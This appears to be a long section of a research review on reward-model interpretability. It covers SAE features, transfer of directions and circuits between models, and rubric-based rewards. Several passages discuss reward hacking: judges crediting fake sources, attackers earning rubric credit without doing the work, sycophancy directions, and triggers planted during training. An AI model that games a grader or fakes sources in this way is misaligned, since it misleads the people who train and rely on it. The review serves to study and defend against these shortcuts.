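### Opposite signs for confidence and formatting

In Nadaf's minimal pairs, Skywork penalised both confident wording and markdown formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded them. Longer answers lowered the score in Skywork and made almost no difference in ArmoRM. If these results held up on larger samples, they would show that findings about shortcuts can fail to transfer even between reward models of the same size and base model family. But Nadaf tested only three pairs for length and two each for confidence and formatting.

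Nadaf reports the results as Cohen's d, the average score difference divided by its standard deviation. With two pairs, d mainly measures how closely the pairs agree. Penalties of 1.0 and 1.1 points give a d of about −15, while penalties of 1 and 3 points give −1.4, even though their average is nearly twice as large. So the d values for sycophancy, −11.9 for ArmoRM and −5.8 for Skywork, don't mean ArmoRM penalises sycophancy twice as strongly.

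The sycophancy result is also consistent with Fein and colleagues' findings. In their much larger test, a newer Skywork model built on Llama agreed with wrong users 31% of the time. A model with that failure rate would still avoid this error in both of two independent cases 48% of the time. The tests also measure different things. Nadaf compared the scores for an honest correction of a false claim and a flattering agreement with it, whereas Fein and colleagues counted how often a user's wrong guess changed the model's choice.

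Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of responses. In Skywork, adding any of these directions to the activation raised the score, even though two of the concepts, confidence and hedging, are near-opposites. The directions probably share something else, such as the difference between more and less detailed answers. The test also isn't an independent causal check, because for all six concepts the score rose by about 2.9 times the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and w_r. This would happen if the library added the direction just before the scoring layer, where w_r alone determines the effect.

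The comparison provides little evidence about transfer because both models are Llama-based and the same size. Nadaf proposes repeating the measurements on Skywork models built on Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and on a Nemotron model with 340 billion. He expects preferences to form later in larger models and attribution to diverge further from patching, but he has not tested this.

### Sparse autoencoders in several reward models

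Most findings about shortcuts concern features, which are finer units than whole MLPs. Since the 2024 study, several researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, have used SAEs with more than one reward model. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searches for features related to safety, and *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds small reward models from the features of ready-made SAEs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses SAEs to find features that change when someone edits a response without changing its meaning.

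| Study | Models | Source of the SAE | Preference data | Features compared across models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3, 3B and 8B | Language model, before reward training | Skywork dataset | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Finished reward model | 102,000 safety comparisons | Only in plots |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B; Llama 3.1, 8B | Ready-made, from the language model | About 1,000 comparisons per task | No |
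| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Four reward models, 4B to 8B | Trained on HH text | Harmlessness and hallucination tests | Definition applies within one model |

### Does a language model's SAE still work after reward training?

If a reward model reuses its base model's features, an SAE trained on the base model should work in the reward model too. Researchers then wouldn't need to train a new SAE for every reward model, and all reward models built on the same base could share one dictionary.

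Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained an SAE on an unmodified Llama's activations at the end of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. They then froze the SAE's encoder and trained the layers below it, together with the scoring weights, on preference data. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2. It scored 71.5% with an SAE trained on every token and 68.4% with a random encoder of the same size.

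The pretrained dictionary clearly helped, so the base model's features contain information useful for predicting preferences. But a random encoder, which started with no meaningful features, achieved most of the same performance. Benchmark accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the features kept their meaning.

The features' meanings could have changed because the layers below the encoder kept learning. The encoder still computes each feature's activity from the activation in the same way, but reward training changes which texts produce a given activation. A feature that was active on polite closings in the language model might be active on refusals in the reward model while keeping the same number in the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues labelled the features using texts that activated them in the finished reward model, and they don't compare these labels with what the features did in the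 original Llama. That comparison would be easy and would directly test Riggs and Brinkmann's suspicion that reward models mostly reuse their base model's features.

The study also covers only two base models, because its 2- and 3-billion-parameter reward models both come from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, cut at different layers. The smaller base model's dictionary has 49,152 entries, so example features with higher numbers, such as 58,353 (calculations and programming), must come from the larger one. Zhang and colleagues don't look for counterparts to these features in the smaller model.

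Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a dictionary still works after a milder change, instruction tuning. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they applied SAEs trained on the pretrained model to the instruction-tuned version. The resulting reward models were competitive with ones built by ordinary fine-tuning on the same small datasets. However, Liu and colleagues trained only a small network on top of the language model and left the language model itself unchanged, so their results don't show whether the dictionary would still work after reward training.

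### Does good performance show that the features matter?

To build a reward model, Liu and colleagues run preferred and rejected responses through the language model and find which SAE features are active more often in one group than in the other. They keep the 128 features most skewed towards each group. For a new response, they project the last token's activation onto the directions of these 256 features and feed the results into the small network, which outputs a score.

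On Gemma 2 9B, the selected features gave an accuracy of 94.4% on a safety dataset, 90.2% on responses to adversarial prompts and 93.6% on questions about common misconceptions. Random directions gave 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, only 1.4 to 2.9 points lower, and using the whole activation worked as well as or slightly better than either. The small gap is not very surprising, because a few hundred random projections of an activation preserve much of the information in it. A reward model can therefore perform well on a set of interpretable features without those features being special. A finding that one model's features also predict preferences in another model would need the same control with random directions.

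The selected features did have a small advantage when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter a chatbot's training data. The chatbot scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher across the three tests than it did with a reward model that used the whole activation. Liu and colleagues think the features are less sensitive to differences between the reward model's training data and the text a chatbot writes.

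Shi and colleagues checked their features by editing the training data. For each feature they summed its activity over all preferred responses (h⁺) and all rejected responses (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranking features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They used these features to find the comparisons that taught safety most strongly, reversed the human choice in 5% of the data, and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and general chat parts of RewardBench.

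| How the reversed pairs were selected | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By the original model's scores | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

At both sizes, selecting pairs by safety features lowered safety accuracy the most and did not lower chat accuracy. Having GPT-4o-mini pick the pairs for the smaller model was much less effective, leaving safety accuracy at 91.9% and lowering chat accuracy to 76.8%. The opposite edit, deleting the 4% of pairs that supported safety least, raised safety accuracy by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger. Those gains are modest, since deleting pairs at random changed the smaller model's accuracy by up to about a point in either direction.

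The experiment shows that Shi and colleagues' procedure works at both sizes, but it doesn't show that the same features exist at both sizes, because they don't match features between the two models. The experiment also doesn't test whether the reward model uses the features to compute its score, since a feature can identify informative training pairs without affecting the score. Their direct causal test covers one feature, which is active on refusals and on text that discourages violence. Multiplying its activity by five raised the scores of 20 preferred safety responses by 1.04 points on average and those of 20 preferred chat responses by 0.02. The effect is specific, but the sample is small, and there is no equivalent test in a second model.

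### Similar labels can hide opposite effects

Looking for similar descriptions is the simplest way to compare features between models, but the examples from these studies show that it could easily give wrong results.

The top-ranked feature in Shi and colleagues' study has an s of +0.59, so it is almost four times as active, if not more, in preferred responses as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harm or discrimination. Perhaps it is active when a response mentions harm, as refusals often do. Another feature, which GPT-4o described as emphasising respect and the avoidance of harm, counts as unsafe because it is more active in rejected responses. In one example, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a move in a video game, so this feature may partly track needless refusals.

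Someone who searched a second reward model for "a feature about harm" could therefore find one with the opposite effect on the score. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on 500 random features, and more than 80% were identical. But the ratings covered only a feature's relevance to safety, and two features with opposite effects can both be highly relevant.

Zhang and colleagues' labels are imprecise in a different way. Their feature for "ethical considerations" is also active on a stock closing line that invites further questions. Two other features, one for general advice and one for calculations and programming, share an example sentence about reusable code. A description generated from a few passages can fit several features in the same model, and more in other models. Comparing features' activity on a shared set of texts, or the signs of their reward weights,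 would be more reliable than comparing their descriptions.

### Features that change under harmless edits

Some features might be unreliable in every reward model, and those would be especially useful to know about. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines unreliable features in a way that researchers can apply to any model with an SAE. The definition uses edits that shouldn't change which response is better, including rewording, added phrases and hidden triggers planted during training.

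For each feature, the method averages its activity over the tokens of each response and takes the absolute difference between the preferred and the rejected response. A feature is unstable if an edit changes this difference by more than a chosen threshold, on average over many pairs. This definition ignores which response has the higher activity. If a feature has an activity of 3 in the preferred response and 1 in the rejected one, and an edit swaps these values, the difference is still 2. The feature therefore counts as stable even though it is now more active in the other response. The definition also leaves out the reward weight, so a feature can be unstable without affecting the score.

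To detect reversed preferences, the method trains a small classifier on these differences. In the study, SAE features separated edited from original pairs much better than raw activations did. The raw activations must contain the same information, since the SAE computes its features from them. Averaging is one likely reason for the advantage, because a feature that is active on just a few tokens stands out in a sparse dictionary, while other tokens can obscure it in a raw activation. Raw activations aren't always worse, though, since Fein and colleagues' linear classifiers separated verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly using the raw activation at the last token.

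The repair instead ranks features by how much their activity rises after an edit, averaged over both preferred and rejected responses, and suppresses those with the largest rises. It would still miss the feature in the example, because the rise in one response cancels the fall in the other. The repair also replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards whatever the SAE failed to capture, even in unedited responses. This may explain part of the accuracy that the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model lost on a general test.

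A list of unstable features applies only to the model, SAE and kind of edit used to produce it. If rewording makes feature 500 unstable in one reward model, we can't expect the same of feature 500 in another model's SAE, because the two features are unrelated directions. The kind of instability might still transfer, but testing that requires applying the same edits to both models and matching the affected features.

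### The closest comparison across base models

Among these studies, only Shi and colleagues show features from different base model families side by side. They trained SAEs for three Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and one Llama 3.2 model (3 billion). They then plotted each model's feature directions using UMAP, which maps high-dimensional data onto two dimensions. In all four plots, safety-related features form clusters, and features for safe behaviour sit apart from features for unsafe behaviour.

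This makes it more plausible that each model has a group of related safety features, but it doesn't show that the groups contain the same ones. UMAP produced each map separately, so positions in the Qwen map don't correspond to positions in the Llama map. The maps also don't show reward weights, so a Qwen feature and a Llama feature could both be in the "unsafe" cluster even if one lowers the score strongly and the other barely lowers it. To check whether the groups contain the same features, researchers would first need to match features between the two models, either by their activity on the same texts or with a learned mapping between the models' activations.

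## Can a feature found in one model be located in another?

Matching features between two reward models is difficult partly because even two SAEs trained on the same model don't learn all the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in the first SAE with one in the second so that the paired directions were as similar as possible on average. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

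Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. So if a link feature from one reward model has no match in a second, the second model may still have it, because a new SAE for the first model might have missed it too.

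Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got more encouraging figures from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference. An older type that penalises total activity had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

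The unstable features were mostly rare surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Riggs and Brinkmann's link features, active on "://" and on the slash after ".com", look like this type. Removing unstable features barely affected GPT-2's predictions of the next word, but a punctuation feature that hardly matters for predicting text could still have a large reward weight.

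Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in largely the same lower-dimensional space. Suppose one SAE has three link features at right angles to one another. A second SAE has three features, each with components of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 along the first three, in a different order for each feature. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no feature passes the 0.7 threshold. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so removing that space just before the scoring layer changes the score by the same amount whichever set defines it. If a shortcut is spread over several features, it therefore makes more sense to look for the space they span than for each feature.

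### Matching features by their activity

Directions in two models can't be compared directly when the models' activations have different lengths or their entries mean different things. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore matched features by what activates them. They ran the same web text through two models, recorded each feature's activity on every token, and paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity was most correlated with its own.

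Every feature gets a partner this way, even those with no real counterpart, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They dropped pairs whose most activating tokens were spaces, punctuation or end-of-text markers, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features shared the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

They then tested whether the remaining features had a similar geometric arrangement in both models, using SVCCA, which finds linear combinations of two sets of vectors that correlate strongly. A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second measure, based on the distances between features, gave only 0.195, but random pairings again scored close to zero. Middle layers matched best. In a comparison of late layers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, 7% of pairs remained after filtering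 and the SVCCA score was 0.3.

This is decent evidence that models of different sizes share some features. The filtering is a problem for reward models because it discards punctuation features, and Riggs and Brinkmann found that several such features changed the score. Lan and colleagues' method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so it could compare two Llama-based reward models, but not a Llama-based one with a Qwen-based one.

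### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids the need to match features between separate dictionaries by training a single dictionary on two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use one on models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They handled differences in tokenization by extending a stretch of tokens in each model until both stretches decoded to the same words. For each pair of stretches, the crosscoder combines the two models' activations into one short list of active features and rebuilds both activations from it. Every feature therefore has a direction in each model.

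The relative length of these directions indicates whether a feature belongs to one model or to both. A feature whose direction has length 0.9 in Llama and 0.1 in Qwen has 90% of its total length in Llama, so it counts as mostly Llama's. However, training favours shared features because they help to rebuild both models' activations. Even the 500 features most skewed towards Llama had 11% of their length in Qwen on average. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for features that could serve only one model. With this change, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen3-8B.

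A feature that seems to be missing from one model may only look that way because of the crosscoder used to compare the two. In a test that didn't depend on the crosscoder, a separately trained linear map translated a feature's direction from its own model into the other. Each version of the direction was then added to the activations of its model, and Claude rated how similar the resulting behaviour was. Many features that looked exclusive to one model in an ordinary crosscoder had the same effect in both.

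The opposite check is to count the exclusive features a crosscoder finds when there are no real differences. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, trains such a "null" crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure. It accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many exclusive features as the null one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also translated a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen. They had found it without the crosscoder, and its cosine similarity to the nearest dictionary feature was only 0.38. To translate it, they took the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighting closer features more. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users much as Llama did. This shows that a direction that makes one chatbot write sycophantic text has a counterpart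 in another, but not that either model would reward such text.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four language models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Its shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs and 57% for an ordinary crosscoder, which explained only 23% for Gemma. The activity of shared features also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as the activity of features matched after separate training. This holds even when active features are selected separately for each model, so the agreement isn't just a result of forcing all four to use the same ones. The researchers could then add a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, keeping the dictionary and its descriptions fixed.

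With a dictionary like this, a researcher could answer the question about reward weights directly. Feature i would have a direction d_i in reward model A and a direction e_i in reward model B. If w_A and w_B are the two models' reward directions, the feature's reward weights would be w_A · d_i and w_B · e_i. After dividing each weight by its model's typical score gap, the researcher could compare thousands of features at once and list those whose weights have opposite signs.

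### Carrying a direction through a linear map

A researcher who wants to locate a single feature in another model may need only a linear map between the two models' activations, rather than a complete dictionary. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* by carrying directions between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

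For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and recorded the activation at the last token, scaled to length 1. With the means subtracted, the source model's activations form the rows of a matrix X and the target's the rows of Y. The map is the ridge regression

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

which predicts Y from X while λ keeps the weights small. A direction δ in the source becomes δW in the target. The method never uses labels from the target, except to judge the result.

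Of the directions tested, the one for correctness most resembles a reward direction. It was computed from 50 questions with known answers by subtracting the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaging the differences across questions. Projecting a candidate answer's activation onto this direction gives its score, and the candidate with the highest score is selected. The second direction separates positive from negative film reviews.

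They measured the benefit of a carried correctness direction by its recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_own − E_0)

Here E_own is the accuracy with the target's own direction, and E_0 is the accuracy when the target picks the answer it finds most probable. For Llama-3.1-70B on ARC, a set of school science questions, E_0 is 58% and E_own is 82%. A carried direction that reached 79% would have a recovery of 21/24, or about 88%.

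The table gives averages over all pairs in which the target's own direction worked. The target models' own sentiment directions averaged 89.5%. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Text used to fit the map | Recovery, ARC | Recovery, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same plus relevant prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
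| Relevant prompts only | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary-question map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The large negative figures occur because choosing among four options with a random direction gives about 25% accuracy, which is lower than the model's unaided accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B on ARC, 25% accuracy would be a recovery of −138%.

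When the map was fitted on data that included relevant prompts, the transferred directions worked almost as well as the target model's own, and the controls show that this wasn't just an effect of the map. The results were similar for a direction that makes a chatbot refuse requests. Recovery was 54% when the map was fitted on ordinary questions and 102% when relevant prompts were added.

Recovery on ARC was only 16%, with a 95% interval that included zero, even though the ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map was fitted only on questions. A map between two reward models therefore needs complete responses, and to transfer a link feature, those responses should include some with links and some without. Ten relevant questions from each dataset raised average ARC recovery to 43%, but the average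 ranged from 14% to 65% across five draws, depending on which ten were used. A hundred questions gave 83%.

Model size made little difference on TruthfulQA once the map had relevant prompts, but small source models were less reliable on ARC. Recoveries from the two smallest ranged from −25% to 89%, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters averaged at least 86%. Most interpretability work on reward models uses models above that size, which is encouraging for transferring findings to larger models. Directions also transferred between pretrained and instruction-tuned models, with recoveries of 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment and 61% to 92% for ARC. This makes transfer into a reward model more plausible but doesn't establish it, because reward training changes a model differently from instruction tuning.

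Carrying a direction from one model to another doesn't always save work. A direction built directly in the target model from labels for the same 200 ARC questions had a recovery of 109%, compared with 88% for the carried one. Labels for shortcut features are often easy to produce. For example, a program can check whether a response contains a link. For such features, a carried direction would mainly be useful as evidence that two models represent the property in corresponding ways.

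### How much of a direction does the map cover?

Armstrong and colleagues explain the role of the prompts with a coverage score, which measures how much of a direction survives the map's penalty:

c = |δS| / |δ|, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

A score of 1 means the data cover the direction completely, and 0 means the activations never vary along it. The calculation needs no labels from the target.

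Suppose, for illustration, that activations have only two dimensions. The first tracks the topic of a response and the second tracks whether it contains a link. The prompts cover many topics but include few links, so

XᵀX = diag(100, 1), with λ = 10

S then multiplies the first component of a direction by 100/110 = 0.91 and the second by 1/11 = 0.09.

| Direction | After multiplying by S | Coverage score |
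|---|---|---|
| Topic only, (1, 0) | (0.91, 0) | 0.91 |
| Link only, (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 |
| Both, (1, 1) | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.91/√2 = 0.65 |

If the target represents topic and links exactly as the source does, the mixed direction should carry over as (1, 1), but it loses almost all of its link component and comes out 39 degrees away. The pure link direction keeps its orientation and only shrinks. Rescaling would fix that if there were no noise, but with real data the rescaled link direction would be ten times as noisy as the topic direction. Adding enough responses with links to raise the second entry from 1 to 100 lifts all three scores to 0.91 and removes the 39-degree error in the mixed direction.

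Armstrong and colleagues prove a general version. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, y = xA + b + ε, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ = |A||δ| / |δA| is at least 1 and grows if A shrinks this direction more than others. In the example κ is 1, so a coverage of 0.65 allows an error of up to 50 degrees, compared with the actual 39.

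Across thousands of combinations of model pair, map and random seed, coverage correlated with recovery at 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. But coverage depends almost entirely on the source model and the prompts, so it doesn't measure whether the two models correspond. When the prompts were held fixed, coverage mostly failed to predict which pairs would transfer well. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the target has no matching direction when coverage is low, and stronger evidence when it is high.

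### Less favourable results

Armstrong and colleagues cite two papers in which directions transferred less well. In *Actionable activation directions for detecting and mitigating emergent misalignment across language model families*, Syed (2026) used ridge regression to map a direction for misaligned behaviour between four model families. The mapped direction changed the target model's behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. In *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*, Agarwal (2026) found that most concepts transferred between models above about 1.7 billion parameters, but results were weaker below that size.

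Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction did transfer to their two smallest targets, with recoveries of 97% and 102%, so small size doesn't always prevent transfer. Poor coverage could explain Syed's result, but testing this would require Syed's models and direction. The interventions may instead have been strong enough for any direction to disrupt the model. Without the comparison to random directions, Syed's result would have looked like a successful transfer.

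*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a clearer failure. When Gemma-2-2B was steered with its own directions, accuracy on a language-steering task was 31% for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech. With directions transferred from Gemma-2-9B, a model in the same family, accuracy fell to 1% and 2%. Languages that were more common in a sample of web text transferred better, which fits the coverage explanation if the map was trained on little Bulgarian or Czech. Reward-model features for rare phrases, such as "Thank you. No problem!", could fail to transfer for the same reason.

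### Carrying a circuit

A direction shows how a model represents a property, but a computation usually involves many components. The set of attention heads and MLPs that a model needs for a task is called a circuit. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer a circuit from a small language model to a larger one.

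One method takes an importance score for each component of the small model and multiplies these scores by a matrix to predict scores for the larger model's components. To learn the matrix, the researchers give the larger model a corrupted prompt, then restore the activations from the original prompt in the components with high predicted scores. Training adjusts the matrix so that restoring as few components as possible recovers the original output. The method therefore tests causal effects in the larger model, unlike a map that only predicts activations.

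Circuits predicted for Llama-3 3B from the 1B model preserved 44% of the 3B model's performance, averaged over six tasks and a range of circuit sizes. For each task, the matrix was trained only on the other tasks. Circuits predicted with a random alignment preserved 25%, and circuits found directly in the 3B model preserved 38%.

The carried circuits' lead over the direct circuits comes from two arithmetic tasks, where the direct method did about as well as random alignment. On the other four tasks, the direct circuits were slightly better, averaging 0.44 against 0.41. Some of the success also doesn't depend on the small model's circuit. When the researchers scrambled the small model's scores, the method still got 0.40 on one set of science questions, compared with 0.47 for the intact scores. The matrix had probably learned which components of the larger model matter for many tasks. Transfer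 weakened as the size gap grew and was much poorer for Qwen-2.5. No test carried a circuit from one model family to another.

The same approach could work for reward models if the training objective were to restore the score instead of the next-word prediction. But on this evidence, a circuit is harder to transfer than a direction, and the whole circuit for something like the link penalty might not transfer to a different base model.

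### Does the second model's score depend on the feature?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models, and locating a feature in a reward model wouldn't show how it affects the score. Suppose a feature for links, mapped from another model, has the direction (0, 1) in the target reward model. Projecting activations onto that direction could identify every response with a link. But if the target's reward direction is (1, 0), the feature has a weight of zero, so links don't affect the score through it. If the reward direction were (1, −0.6), the same mapped direction would have a weight of −0.6 and links would lower the score.

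Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness and sentiment directions only to read judgements from activations, and never tested whether adding or removing these directions changed the model's behaviour. They cite Usama and Chang's *Convergence without understanding* (2026), which found that information shared by several models could be decoded from each of them but had little causal influence on their predictions.

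*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives another reason to treat reading from a model and steering it separately. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the direction that best predicted whether a model would fail to answer a question correctly was not the best one for changing its behaviour. The paper also uses a different transfer method for each. To steer the target model, it maps a direction from the source model into the target, whereas to read from the target, it maps the target's activations into the source and applies the source's probe there.

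Feature directions and reward directions must be mapped between reward models differently, because a model adds a feature direction to an activation but computes the reward from the activation's dot product with the reward direction. Suppose the target model stores the second entry of the source model's activations at ten times the scale. A feature direction of (1, 1) in the source then becomes (1, 10) in the target, while a reward direction of (1, 1) must become (1, 0.1) to give the same scores. The feature's reward weight, which is the dot product of the two directions, is 2 in the source and remains 2 in the target, since (1, 0.1) · (1, 10) = 2. Mapping the reward direction as if it were a feature would give (1, 10) · (1, 10) = 101. A researcher needs to map the reward direction only for some purposes, for instance to test whether two reward models depend on the same information. To find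 how the target treats the feature, a researcher would use the target's own reward direction.

Another difficulty is that models correspond less well at the last layer, the only place where a reward weight describes a feature's full effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' data, a linear map explained 62% of the variance in the target model's activations a quarter of the way through the network, 47% halfway and 34% at the last layer. A feature is therefore easier to locate in the middle layers, but measuring its effect there requires a causal test.

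*SteerRM* (2026) identifies SAE features for markdown formatting in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and suppresses the same features in five other reward models. All six models share a base model, so the same SAE dictionary can be used for each without mapping features between them. Accuracy on the hard part of the test, where formatting misleads a reward model, improved in all five, including by 14.2% in URM and 28.4% in a Tulu model. But accuracy on the easy part fell more than it did in Skywork, apparently because models such as Tulu's also used the features to judge whether an answer was clear and well structured.

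The formatting features affected the score in all six models, but removing them did more damage in some than in others. Removing a feature can therefore fix one reward model but take useful information out of another that has the same feature. *SteerRM* does not establish what would happen between reward models with different base models, where researchers would first need a map or a joint dictionary to find the features.

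## How closely do open reward models resemble those used in production?

Outsiders can't use these methods on the reward models behind ChatGPT or Claude because they don't have the weights. Also, some of the rewards that developers now describe come from systems without a scoring layer.

OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, but it doesn't say which signals come from single-score reward models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. To teach Beam safety, accuracy and helpfulness, the company combined automatic checks, rubrics applied by a language-model judge, and generative reward models, which write out a judgement. DeepSeek relies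 heavily on tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's gains from this stage of training to better synthetic data and training environments.

Rewards also account for only part of a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to align Claude, but it also trains Claude on documents that fit its written principles and on demonstrations of good answers.

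### How each kind of signal produces a score

An automatic check compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program's tests. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks by breaking quality into separate criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes the cost, which is that the reward then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula:

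r = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is that criterion's weight.

For its office tasks, Reflection converted rubric scores into a reward of 1 or 0 at a threshold, so the effect of a shortcut on the reward depends on the rest of the response. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a rubric for a financial report gives 5 points for a correct total, 3 for real sources and 2 for a clear layout. A report with a correct total, a clear layout and fake sources scores 0.7, so its reward is 0. If the judge accepts the fake sources as real, the score rises to 1.0 and the reward to 1. If the total is wrong, the same mistake by the judge raises the score only from 0.2 to 0.5, and the reward stays at 0.

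Before training, Reflection looked for such weaknesses by giving attackers the rubric and having them try to earn credit without doing the work. One judge then applied the rubric to the results, while another checked whether they achieved the underlying goal. Reflection used disagreements between the judges to find tasks that a model could exploit.

Generative reward models can fill in rubrics too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained one to match the median of several frontier models' scores for each response. Training supervised only the structured fields of the output, not the free-form reasoning. Because nothing directly rewarded the model for explaining its scores accurately, reading its reasoning is not a safe substitute for a causal test.

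### Which tools work without a scoring layer?

| Reward signal | Source of the score | Internal tools that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | Final activation projected onto w_r | Attribution, SAEs and causal tests |
| Generative reward model | A verdict after written reasoning | SAEs and causal tests; attribution for the verdict only |
| Rubric judge | Weighted verdicts on separate criteria | The same, one criterion at a time |
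| Automatic check | A program | None, but researchers can read the program |

Minimal pairs work for all four. Nadaf had to adapt the standard interpretability tools because they assume an output layer that scores every word. A language-model judge still has that layer. If u_yes and u_no are the output weights for "Yes" and "No", then, leaving out constants,

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = (u_yes − u_no) · h

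The direction u_yes − u_no therefore replaces w_r for this verdict, and a feature with direction d_i has weight (u_yes − u_no) · d_i.

Ratings from 1 to 5 are less convenient. The expected rating is E = Σ r P(r), and, if we consider only the five rating tokens, its gradient with respect to h is

Σ P(r) (r − E) u_r

If a judge splits its probability evenly between 3 and 4, this is ¼(u_4 − u_3), but for an even split between 1 and 2 it is ¼(u_2 − u_1), which may point in a quite different direction. A feature's weight can therefore change from one response to the next. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, these formulas cover only the last step and miss any effect a feature has on the verdict by changing an earlier sentence.

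Other methods avoid the grader's internals altogether. Reflection forecasts how common a behaviour will become from the share π of responses that show it and its advantage g, the number of standard deviations by which those responses outscore others to the same prompt. The log-odds L of the behaviour follow

dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant fitted on one earlier run. Since π(1 − π) is 0.01 when 1% of responses show the behaviour and 0.25 when half do, a rare habit grows slowly at first and then speeds up. A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. Reflection used its forecasts to design filters and reward changes against rigid templates and unnecessary markdown.

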